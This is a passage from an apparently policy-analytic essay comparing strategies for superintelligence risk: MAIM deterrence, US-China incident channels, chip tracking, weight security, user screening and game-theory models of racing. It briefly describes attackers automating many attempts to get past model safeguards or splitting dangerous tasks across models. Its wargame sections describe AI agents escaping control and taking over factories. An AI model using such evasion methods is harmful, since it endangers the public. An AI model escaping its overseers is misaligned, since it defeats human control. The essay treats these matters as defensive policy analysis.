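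Regular use of a communication channel would make silence in an emergency less likely. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the 1998 agreement under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* similarly proposes routine exchanges outside emergencies, limited to technical facts and free of binding commitments. Because a 2024 AI meeting in Geneva stalled, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. They would also keep export controls off the agenda.

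This narrow design suits accidents, but engineers can't settle the questions raised by a crisis over sabotage. If Beijing suspected an attack, it would want to know whether Washington had ordered it, whether more was coming, and what would end it. Answering would take someone who can reach the president quickly. Two lines would be sensible, one for technical staff to use every week and another for leaders, with a rule for when the technical staff must alert the leaders. If everyone shared one line, Beijing might stop answering routine technical messages whenever the two governments quarrelled.

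The first Cold War hotline suggests that the leaders' line should carry written text. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand its urgent messages to a telegraph courier. According to Lawfare, both governments then decided that ordinary diplomacy was too slow for the nuclear age. The hotline they created in 1963 carried text, which gives translators time to avoid mistakes and leaves a record that officials can check. Now that AI can imitate a leader's voice, text is also harder to fake than a telephone call, provided both sides have agreed on how to authenticate the messages.

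The system also needs to include the companies, because they would usually know about an accident before their governments did. An American developer whose model had entered a Chinese network would need to know whom to call in Washington, how soon, and whether it would be punished for admitting the mistake. If the company waited three days for its lawyers to approve a statement, the news would be three days late however fast the government hotline was.

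## Restraining terrorists, criminals and rogue states

Crisis lines and escalation ladders are designed for disputes between governments. A terrorist group may have no territory, its membership may be unknown, and some of its members may want to die. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose using threats only to constrain the intent of major powers, and rely on nonproliferation to limit the capabilities of rogue actors, who they say "are less predictable".

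In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. AI could supply the expertise that a similar group lacks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons dramatically easier by 2027. Giving defenders the same AI might not be enough, because an engineered disease could spread long before anyone had a treatment, and power and water companies often run software with known flaws for years.

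### Can threats deter terrorists?

Some research on terrorism is more hopeful about threats. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, respond to sceptics who say that terrorists are irrational, that many are too committed to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation. They argue that most groups choose their methods to serve definite goals, which is all the rationality deterrence needs. Governments can usually find some members if they make it a priority, and they can set back a group's cause without finding anyone, for instance by sending aid to the government the group is fighting.

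A large attack also needs people who are less committed than the bomber. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study of al-Qaeda, lists financiers, recruiters and logisticians among them. A rich donor has a lot to lose. Suicide bombers are willing to die but usually care whether the mission succeeds, so good defences can discourage them. Davis and Jenkins were objecting to relying on deterrence alone when they called it "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism.

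Trager and Zagorcheva advise governments to aim their threats at the early stages of a plot. Suppose a plotter values a successful attack at 100. At the start, with a 10 percent chance of success, the plot is worth 10, so an expected penalty slightly above 10 is enough to deter the plotter. Once everything is in place and the chance is 90 percent, the expected penalty has to exceed 90. The planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 took about five years, which gave governments many chances to interfere.

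AI weakens this argument. If a model raises the early chance of success from 10 to 30 percent, the penalty has to triple. If the model also does the work of a chemist or a programmer, the plot needs fewer accomplices, so a government has fewer people to deter. But a lone attacker still needs suppliers, such as companies that make DNA to order or rent out computers, and those companies have money and reputations to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume AI developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause great harm, which is another form of deterrence aimed at suppliers.

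Trager and Zagorcheva would deter a highly committed group by threatening its cause instead of its members. In the southern Philippines, the American and Philippine governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, and could withdraw the concessions if the group helped al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva also credited a 1996 agreement with largely keeping Hezbollah from attacking targets inside Israel, but in the summer of 2006 Hezbollah and Israel went to war and Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into Israel. Such bargains suit a group with a local cause it wants to keep pursuing, but offer nothing to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter an enemy whose preferences are exactly opposed to their own.

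Criminals are easier to deter because most of them want to live and spend their money. In 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. The gang soon announced that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, and within days it said it was closing down. But criminals who avoid causing a catastrophe themselves may still sell a stolen AI model to someone who would cause one.

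The evidence for all this is fairly thin. The research firm NSI (2024) notes that the study of deterring terrorism is still a small field, only a little over two decades old. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that threats could deter members of terrorist networks only if they were harsher than Americans would accept. Threats seem worth making against donors, sponsors and suppliers, but a strategy can't depend on them to stop the few people who would release a disease.

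### State sponsors and rogue states

A government that shelters terrorists has territory to lose, and its leaders usually want to stay in power. Trager and Zagorcheva expect even a well-armed sponsor to avoid helping with very large attacks, because the victim's response would grow with the damage. Davis and Jenkins wanted the United States to threaten any state that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction on its soil, and to announce that it would accept weaker evidence of guilt.

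Their advice about evidence looks worse after Iraq, which the United States invaded the following year over weapons that did not exist. For AI, "tolerated" is also too broad. A government that lets a company publish a model able to help with biological weapons is arguably tolerating their spread. On that reading, the United States might have to threaten China, and might be breaking the rule itself. A narrower rule would cover governments that knowingly give a group model weights, chips, laboratories or refuge for an attack. Some weak states would break even that rule because they can't control their own territory, and it would be better to help them than to threaten them.

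North Korea is the clearest case of a rogue state. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It is not known to have a frontier AI project, so MAIM's usual threat has no target. Other states would have to threaten wider punishment, which North Korea's nuclear weapons make dangerous to carry out. Still, its leaders want to survive, and they have a population to protect from disease. Davis and Jenkins suggested stressing that, because people travel, a disease released in America would soon kill people in the attackers' own region. That should worry a government more than it would worry a cult that hopes for the end of the world.

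Rogue states also affect deterrence between the major powers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM works only if destabilising AI is confined to rational actors, so a large stock of smuggled chips in a rogue state would weaken that deterrence.

### Tracking chips

Under the licensing scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, sellers of advanced chips would have to name the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check the chips in a building against the records, and would confirm that obsolete chips had been disposed of. New firmware could make a chip report its location, or stop working unless it regularly received permission. These measures need the cooperation of chip makers, resellers, data centre owners and officials in every country the chips pass through.

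Smugglers have found several ways around the current rules. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes American prosecutions involving respectable-looking companies, relabelled goods and transit points in South-East Asia. The American government has responded by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for firms based in the United States. On 8 December prosecutors charged a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly conspired with other businessmen to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the smugglers allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left. The advocacy group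 FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

Location checks would help against replicas, because a fake server can't answer a coded message meant for the real chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in March, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted. By December it was part of the House's annual defence bill, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress was expected to pass the new controls within days.

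Chip makers and their critics dispute whether the checks would work. The industry's trade association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that some kinds of location report are easy to fake and that timing a chip's replies often can't locate it precisely. The warning about fakes is more serious, since an export inspector mostly needs to know which country a chip is in rather than its exact location.

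The bill is weaker than the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Commerce Department could choose inspections or company attestations instead of electronic checks. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, and gives officials up to a year to impose any requirement. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy affiliate of Hendrycks's research centre, stresses that the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing. A smuggled chip might therefore keep working even after revealing its location.

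The smuggling cases all concern China, and chip tracking is much less useful against terrorists. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which no terrorist group is likely to be able to afford. Running a finished model can take only a few servers, which a group could buy or rent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose counting the advanced chips that are unaccounted for. If a few hundred were missing, a rogue state would struggle to train a powerful model with them, but a terrorist would have more than enough to run one.

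### Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. To prevent theft, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to let few employees near the weights, add several layers of security and watch for disloyal staff, some of whom might leak a model because they think the technology should be free. Governments would have to help by allowing stricter background checks and sharing what they know about hackers. One unusual suggestion is for companies to announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that no thief could trust a stolen copy.

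The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing and secure weight modules among the top ten priorities in AI security. Confidential computing processes a model's weights inside a sealed part of the chip, which makes them harder to copy even for someone who controls the rest of the machine. A secure weight module would be hardware built to hold the weights and resist tampering. In July 2026 both were still listed as work to be done, and Gekker and colleagues wrote that companies and governments had yet to adopt systematic practices. Part of the reason is that a company bears the cost of its own security, while most of the harm from a leak would fall on other people. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose public money for protection that no company could justify commercially.

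Police can recover stolen uranium, but a single failure to prevent the theft of a file is permanent because they can never be sure that they have found every copy.

### Screening users and refusing requests

Most people use a powerful model through its developer's website or software, so the developer can check who they are and what they ask. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add filters that scan questions and answers, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on a weapon. Identity checks let a virologist get help that an anonymous stranger can't. Governments would also have to test the safeguards, because much of the knowledge about such weapons is secret.

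Identity checks make the filters far more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one worked, but an attacker can use software to make that many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. An attacker with unlimited tries will probably get through. If the company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts, and getting them becomes expensive and conspicuous if each requires a verified identity.

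Screening fails when a dangerous request looks ordinary. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. An attacker can also divide a task into harmless-looking parts and give them to different companies' models, so that no company sees the whole task.

Because of this difficulty, Anthropic released its best hacking model in stages in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review published by Epoch AI in June, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. On 9 June, after defenders had had a head start of about two months, Anthropic launched a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards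 that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

### If 1,000 groups could do it

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to rely on any one barrier. Suppose AI makes 1,000 groups capable of a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of attempting one in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 500 capable groups, it is about 39 percent. The table adds deterrence that halves each group's willingness to try, and defences that stop nine in ten attempts.

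| Measures in place | Capable groups | Yearly chance per group of an attempt that defences do not stop | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Denial halves the number of groups | 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 99% |
| Deterrence halves their willingness | 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% | 99% |
| Denial and deterrence | 500 | 0.05% | 22% | 92% |
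| Denial, deterrence and defences | 500 | 0.005% | 2.5% | 22% |

Halving the number of capable groups reduces the risk as much as halving their willingness to act, so deterrence is useful even if it works on only some of them. But neither reduces the risk much over a decade. To keep the ten-year risk below 10 percent by denial alone, governments would have to cut the number of capable groups from 1,000 to about ten.

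The calculation wrongly treats the groups as alike. Suppose that, of 1,000 groups, ten each have a 10 percent yearly chance of trying and the other 990 would never try. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year is then 65 percent, and denying AI to 500 of the harmless groups would not reduce it.

Attempts by different groups may not be independent. One leaked model or one widely shared way round a safeguard could help every group at once, and a successful attack could inspire imitators. Suppose a leak happens in one year out of ten, and each group has a 1 percent chance of attempting an attack in that year and no chance in other years. The average for each group is still 0.1 percent a year. The yearly chance of at least one attempt is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if the groups acted independently, but a leak year now brings ten attempts on average, perhaps too many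 for hospitals or police to handle. Halving the number of groups would reduce that average to five but barely change the 10 percent chance of at least one attempt. If the danger comes from shared leaks, preventing the leak is much more useful than pursuing the groups one by one.

Pursuing 1,000 groups would also exceed any government's resources. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. This could restrain known groups that attack regularly, but it would not restrain an unknown person who plans a single attack.

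### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. They can't see what people then do with the model, and users can strip out its safeguards or train it further on dangerous material. No one can withdraw it once it is published. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that open models bring clear benefits, including for safety research, and would forbid publication only when a model's capabilities pass a dangerous threshold, such as the skill of an expert virologist.

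Open models also limit what the other barriers can achieve. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in early December that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap holds, even a company that completely prevents terrorists from using or stealing its newest model gains only about three months before they can download something similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in hacking ability. Claude Mythos Preview had a limited release in April, so a gap of that length would put an open model of similar skill in October or November 2026, though it might take longer because Mythos was so far ahead of the trend.

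Whether those months are enough depends on the defence. Software companies can fix many flaws in half a year, especially if they get the new model early. A water company that can't update its equipment has to disconnect it from the internet or prepare to run it by hand. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to first approval, so a government that began preparing only when a dangerous closed model appeared would be too late. Governments need disease surveillance, protective equipment and fast vaccine production beforehand. They could also require companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers, which helps whichever model an attacker uses.

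A ban on publishing dangerous weights could hold back a capability for longer, but only if the right countries joined. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier. An American ban alone would change little, because people could still download the better Chinese model. A Chinese ban alone might lengthen the delay from three months to six. If both countries agreed, the delay could last until someone stole a model or a developer elsewhere caught up. That might take years, but more developers would have to comply as training got cheaper, so denial is best understood as a way to gain time for defences.

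### What Washington and Beijing could do together

Rivals have cooperated on such dangers before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in Russia and its neighbours under the Nunn–Lugar programme, because loose uranium threatened everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want Washington to urge China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. The two governments could also adopt the same limit on publishing weights, require the same checks on DNA orders, and warn each other when someone steals a model or finds a general way round safeguards. They could send these warnings through the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September 2026. As North Korea's main trading partner, China could do more than the United States to keep chips out of that country.

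The United States and China would probably disagree about whom to call a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, and China objected strongly. It seems easier to agree on which AI capabilities are dangerous than on a list of enemies.

Biology is also a more promising subject for cooperation than hacking. If Beijing falsely declared that a Chinese model couldn't help make a disease, an outbreak caused with the model's help could reach China too, so each government has a selfish reason to test honestly. Each could use its own secret knowledge in the tests and share only the conclusion. Cyberattacks can stay in one country, and a government may quietly tolerate criminals who attack only its rival. Chip tracking is the hardest subject, because a system that could find a terrorist's chips would also find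 those smuggled into China.

### Mistaking a group for a government

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and again on Iraq. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an American government scientist, who died before any trial.

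AI will make such mistakes more likely, because investigators often treat great skill as a sign that a state was responsible. If states carry out nine highly skilled attacks a year and private groups carry out one, an official who blames a state for each attack is right 90 percent of the time. If AI lets private groups carry out nine as well, the same official is right only half the time. Escaped AI agents add another source of attacks that no government ordered.

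MAIM makes attacks by third parties more dangerous because it leads the United States and China to expect anonymous sabotage from each other. A group that wanted a war between them could attack an AI laboratory in one country and let that country's government blame the other. Even a criminal who only wanted a ransom could cause the same mistake by accident.

Joint investigation would help identify the attacker, but a victim may not want to show its rival a damaged laboratory. The two governments could instead promise to tell each other privately whenever they carry out sabotage to enforce an agreed red line. An attack that neither admitted would then be more likely to have come from someone else. Both governments would give up the deniability that makes covert sabotage attractive, and if either broke the promise once, the other could no longer rely on its denials.

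## Comparing complete designs

A promise to admit to sabotage is useful only if sabotage is part of the strategy. Some critics of MAIM would leave sabotage out, and others would use force only to back up an agreement. Every approach to superintelligence has serious weaknesses, so comparing MAIM with these alternatives is fairer than comparing it with an ideal.

### The main alternatives to MAIM

Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, combines mutual pledges not to attack AI projects with close intelligence monitoring of foreign programmes and enough investment to keep pace with them. Its central element is resilience, which Mazarr applies to much more than data centres. He would protect power and water systems, greatly improve cybersecurity, train the public, and prepare essential services to keep working when some of their systems fail.

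Resilient Equilibrium still involves deterrence. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate in so many ways that nobody could expect to get away with attacking its AI.

The strategy depends heavily on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects. He thinks superintelligence will arrive at different times in different fields, especially if developers need new kinds of models to reach it. No country would then gain total power at a single moment, and the main dangers would be separate incidents, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid. He concedes that a single profound threshold could change this.

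Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout (RAND, April 2026) also relies on resilience, but they want it to work whatever course AI takes. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI made possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review, the plan includes a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up this work and a national intelligence centre for AI.

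The blogger objects that a fast recursion could make countermeasures obsolete before they were ready. This is a good objection to the half of the plan that relies on countermeasures, because a countermeasure has to be ready before the weapon is. It doesn't apply to measures like backup power supplies, which are just as useful whether superintelligence takes ten months or ten years. So Rideout depends on the speed of progress, though less than Resilient Equilibrium does.

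The most restrictive alternative is an international agreement to halt advanced AI. Abecassis recalls that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, called for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky's plan and Abecassis's preferred red line, at chip production or large data centres, both assume that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress before smarter-than-human systems exist.

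A halt has considerable public support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans wanted developers to wait until superintelligence was demonstrably safe and controllable.

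Other proposals would slow AI down instead of stopping it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any deal that leaves China permanently in second place, and thinks Washington needs the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

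Opponents argue that restraint would sacrifice too much. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues). This warning is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it is much weaker against an agreement that also stops China.

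A halt depends less than the other strategies on how fast a recursion would run, because nobody would start one. But it has to be in force before anyone can start one, and governments rarely agree on anything so large in a year or two. If progress is slow, countries would also lose the most under a halt, because they would give up years of benefits to avoid dangers they might have been able to manage.

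### Would states choose to race?

Whether governments would accept a halt depends partly on whether racing is in their interest. Researchers who have studied this with game theory disagree, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

The most pessimistic result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are already racing, and each can either deploy a powerful AI or let the other do it first. V is the value of a safe AI, I the cost of building it, π the chance that it is safe, D the harm that each state suffers in a disaster, and S the loser's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

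Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both include the expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a state compares them. If the loser's share is less than half, deploying first is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π],

however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. A state would deploy for any prize above 12.5, although it can expect to benefit only if the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the prize is 30, deploying first brings an expected loss of 6, but coming second brings an expected loss of 20, so the state deploys. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the state would still deploy for any prize above 12.5, but it could expect to benefit only if the prize were above 262.5.

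A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. In the example, if it thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, it would deploy however small the prize.

This result depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the state waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that otherwise both countries stay as they are, with a payoff of 0. With a prize of 30, the state should wait if r is below 30 percent. If the disaster is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 93 percent. So a worse disaster does deter a state that thinks its rival might also hold back.

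Tan contrasts the model with an earlier one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for RAND in 2025, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. Cooperation can last in that model if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan thinks it is too late for that choice because each side now expects the other to accelerate. This may be right about 2026, but it is a political judgement that the mathematics does not support or refute. States in Tan's model cannot sabotage each other, so the result does not directly count against MAIM, which in the model's terms is an attempt to make r smaller.

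Tan proposes making whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit, and sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would delay deployment until the prize was worth the risk to the two countries together. Inspections alone would help less. Early in the race, a state that knew its rival was far from finishing could be more careful. But a state that learned its rival was nearly finished might rush out an unsafe system.

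Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because their model lets both states stop. Each state chooses either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make its AI as safe as possible. If losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If the harm seems small and the two states are nearly level, both race. In other cases, both would prefer a shared pause but each fears the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing. A shared pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

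The choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on the 15 percent risk of losing control. As a simplification, suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a shared pause is worth 0.5, and a state that races alone is sure to finish first. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from losing control, so a pause is better if C is above about 2.3. If the risk is 5 percent, which Roussel and colleagues give as a typical median forecast for human extinction, C has to be above 9 for a pause to be better. People can therefore accept the same model and still disagree about a moratorium because they disagree about the risk.

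Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence includes statements by prominent researchers, polls, and a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures. But most of this evidence is about scientists and the public, while their model depends on Chinese and American leaders becoming more worried. There is some sign of that in the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, which reported in September 2026 that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting.

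*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage as an option for the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. The two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Powerful "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make things worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and even then it is cooperation on nonproliferation.

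Root's model supports MAIM's forecast that states will sabotage each other, but gives little support for adopting MAIM as a policy, because mutual sabotage leaves both countries worse off than cooperation would. It also suggests that a shared fear of accidents and terrorists is a better basis for an agreement than a wish for faster growth.

Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. This holds only if each government can check on the other, unless restraint is worthwhile even against a rival that keeps racing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that independent auditors can verify. An American auditor can already do some of this verification at an American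 company, but neither country has let the other's inspectors try.

In several of these models, the loser's fate matters as much as the size of the disaster. Racing is attractive in Tan's model because the loser gets almost nothing, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier. Whether the loser would get so little is still an open question. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, and treats both as possible. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect a country without superintelligence, the loser would keep its independence, and the pressure to race would be weaker than in the more pessimistic models.

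### What happened when people played it out

Tabletop exercises show how people respond to problems that a model leaves out. Abecassis observed that sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them in two kinds of exercise, one based on *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race to superintelligence. He does not say how many games were played. The result also depends on the rules, because whoever runs an exercise usually decides how much damage an attack does.

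The developers of another game, Intelligence Rising, drew lessons from 43 sessions over four years. Four teams typically play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Companies also tended to stress safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. The governments' use of force fits the forecast behind MAIM that states will attack a leader even without a doctrine of doing so.

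In a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that the moderator announced this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The move is useful evidence of what an American team might try under pressure, but the greater chance of invasion is only the moderator's opinion.

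RAND has published more detail about its own exercises, in which players advise the American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government help. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

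The players had the same information, so their prior beliefs seem to have mattered more than the facts of the crisis. A government's choice between MAIM and a halt might similarly depend on who takes part in the decision.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game about a different crisis, played four times by 50 people in all. At least 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. In the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, investigators traced it to AI agents that had escaped control and were taking over factories.

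Players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and move forces to prevent further action by China, for instance around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China, and if an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States would find it hard to prepare for war with China while asking it to help shut down infected machines on the internet. Players also favoured more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether further attacks would follow.

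These exercises are good for finding decisions that nobody has prepared for, but they cannot show how likely war is or whether real sabotage would work. In both RAND exercises, every participant advised the American president, so the results are weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do.

### Five cases

Suppose a company starts a recursion that runs at ten times normal speed, and the rival government learns about it after a month, when the company's lead has already grown by nine months. MAIM was designed for this case. The rival can attack at once, though each month it hesitates adds another nine months to the lead. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium does badly here because the rival has promised not to attack, and the company has spread out and protected its computers so that an attack would probably fail. If he is wrong that progress will be gradual, his strategy protects the most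 dangerous project.

Under AGI Rideout, the company would do ten years' worth of research in the year it might take to build a countermeasure. But the company's country would also need time to turn that research into weapons, and its rival might still have a nuclear deterrent. Rideout could therefore prevent defeat, but it would not stop the company from losing control of its AI. A halt would do best if it were already working, because the company could not gather enough computing power without being noticed. In late 2026, however, the leading companies already have large numbers of chips, so inspectors would have to watch existing data centres as well as new ones.

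*Slow, uneven progress.* Suppose instead that American AI is better at cyberattack, Chinese AI is better at controlling robots, and both improve a little every month. MAIM gives governments no obvious moment to act, so either they never carry out the threat or a nervous government eventually attacks over a small change. Resilient Equilibrium suits this case best, because each country has time to repair its weaknesses and can see that it is not about to lose everything. AGI Rideout also works well, since countries have time to develop countermeasures. A halt would prevent some accidents, but governments would struggle to justify it for years while patients waited for medicines that AI might have discovered.

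*A hidden project.* Under MAIM, a country cannot threaten to sabotage a project that nobody has found, although it can threaten known sites until their owners admit inspectors. Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller rely less on finding the project in time, because they prepare for surprises. But if every country prepares by hiding and dispersing its AI facilities to protect them, a concealed site no longer suggests that anyone is cheating. Rideout still needs warning of new weapons, but a weapon in production may be easier to spot than a breakthrough inside a computer.

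A halt makes cheating more rewarding. A secret project running at a quarter of normal speed would gain three months a year on rivals that had stopped, while in an open race it would fall nine months behind each year. But during a halt, inspectors would have fewer legitimate projects to confuse with the secret one, and its slow pace would give them longer to find it. So a halt could survive a small amount of cheating for a while, but probably not a large secret project with its own supply of chips.

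A terrorist attack blamed on a rival is MAIM's worst case, because each government already expects secret sabotage from the other. The pledge in Resilient Equilibrium would make this mistake a little less likely, and better intelligence would help to correct it. But Mazarr also wants retaliation to be nearly certain, which is dangerous if the victim has blamed the wrong country. AGI Rideout has an advantage here because a country that keeps working after an attack can wait for better evidence. Players in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues wanted such measures, including stronger cyberdefences and the isolation of data centres that might be infected, which would be useful no matter who was responsible.

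Under a halt, inspectors from both countries might help to find the culprit. But enforcement is risky because a group that wanted a war could plant evidence of a forbidden project. This forgery would be much more dangerous under a treaty that promised air strikes than under one that called for an inspection first.

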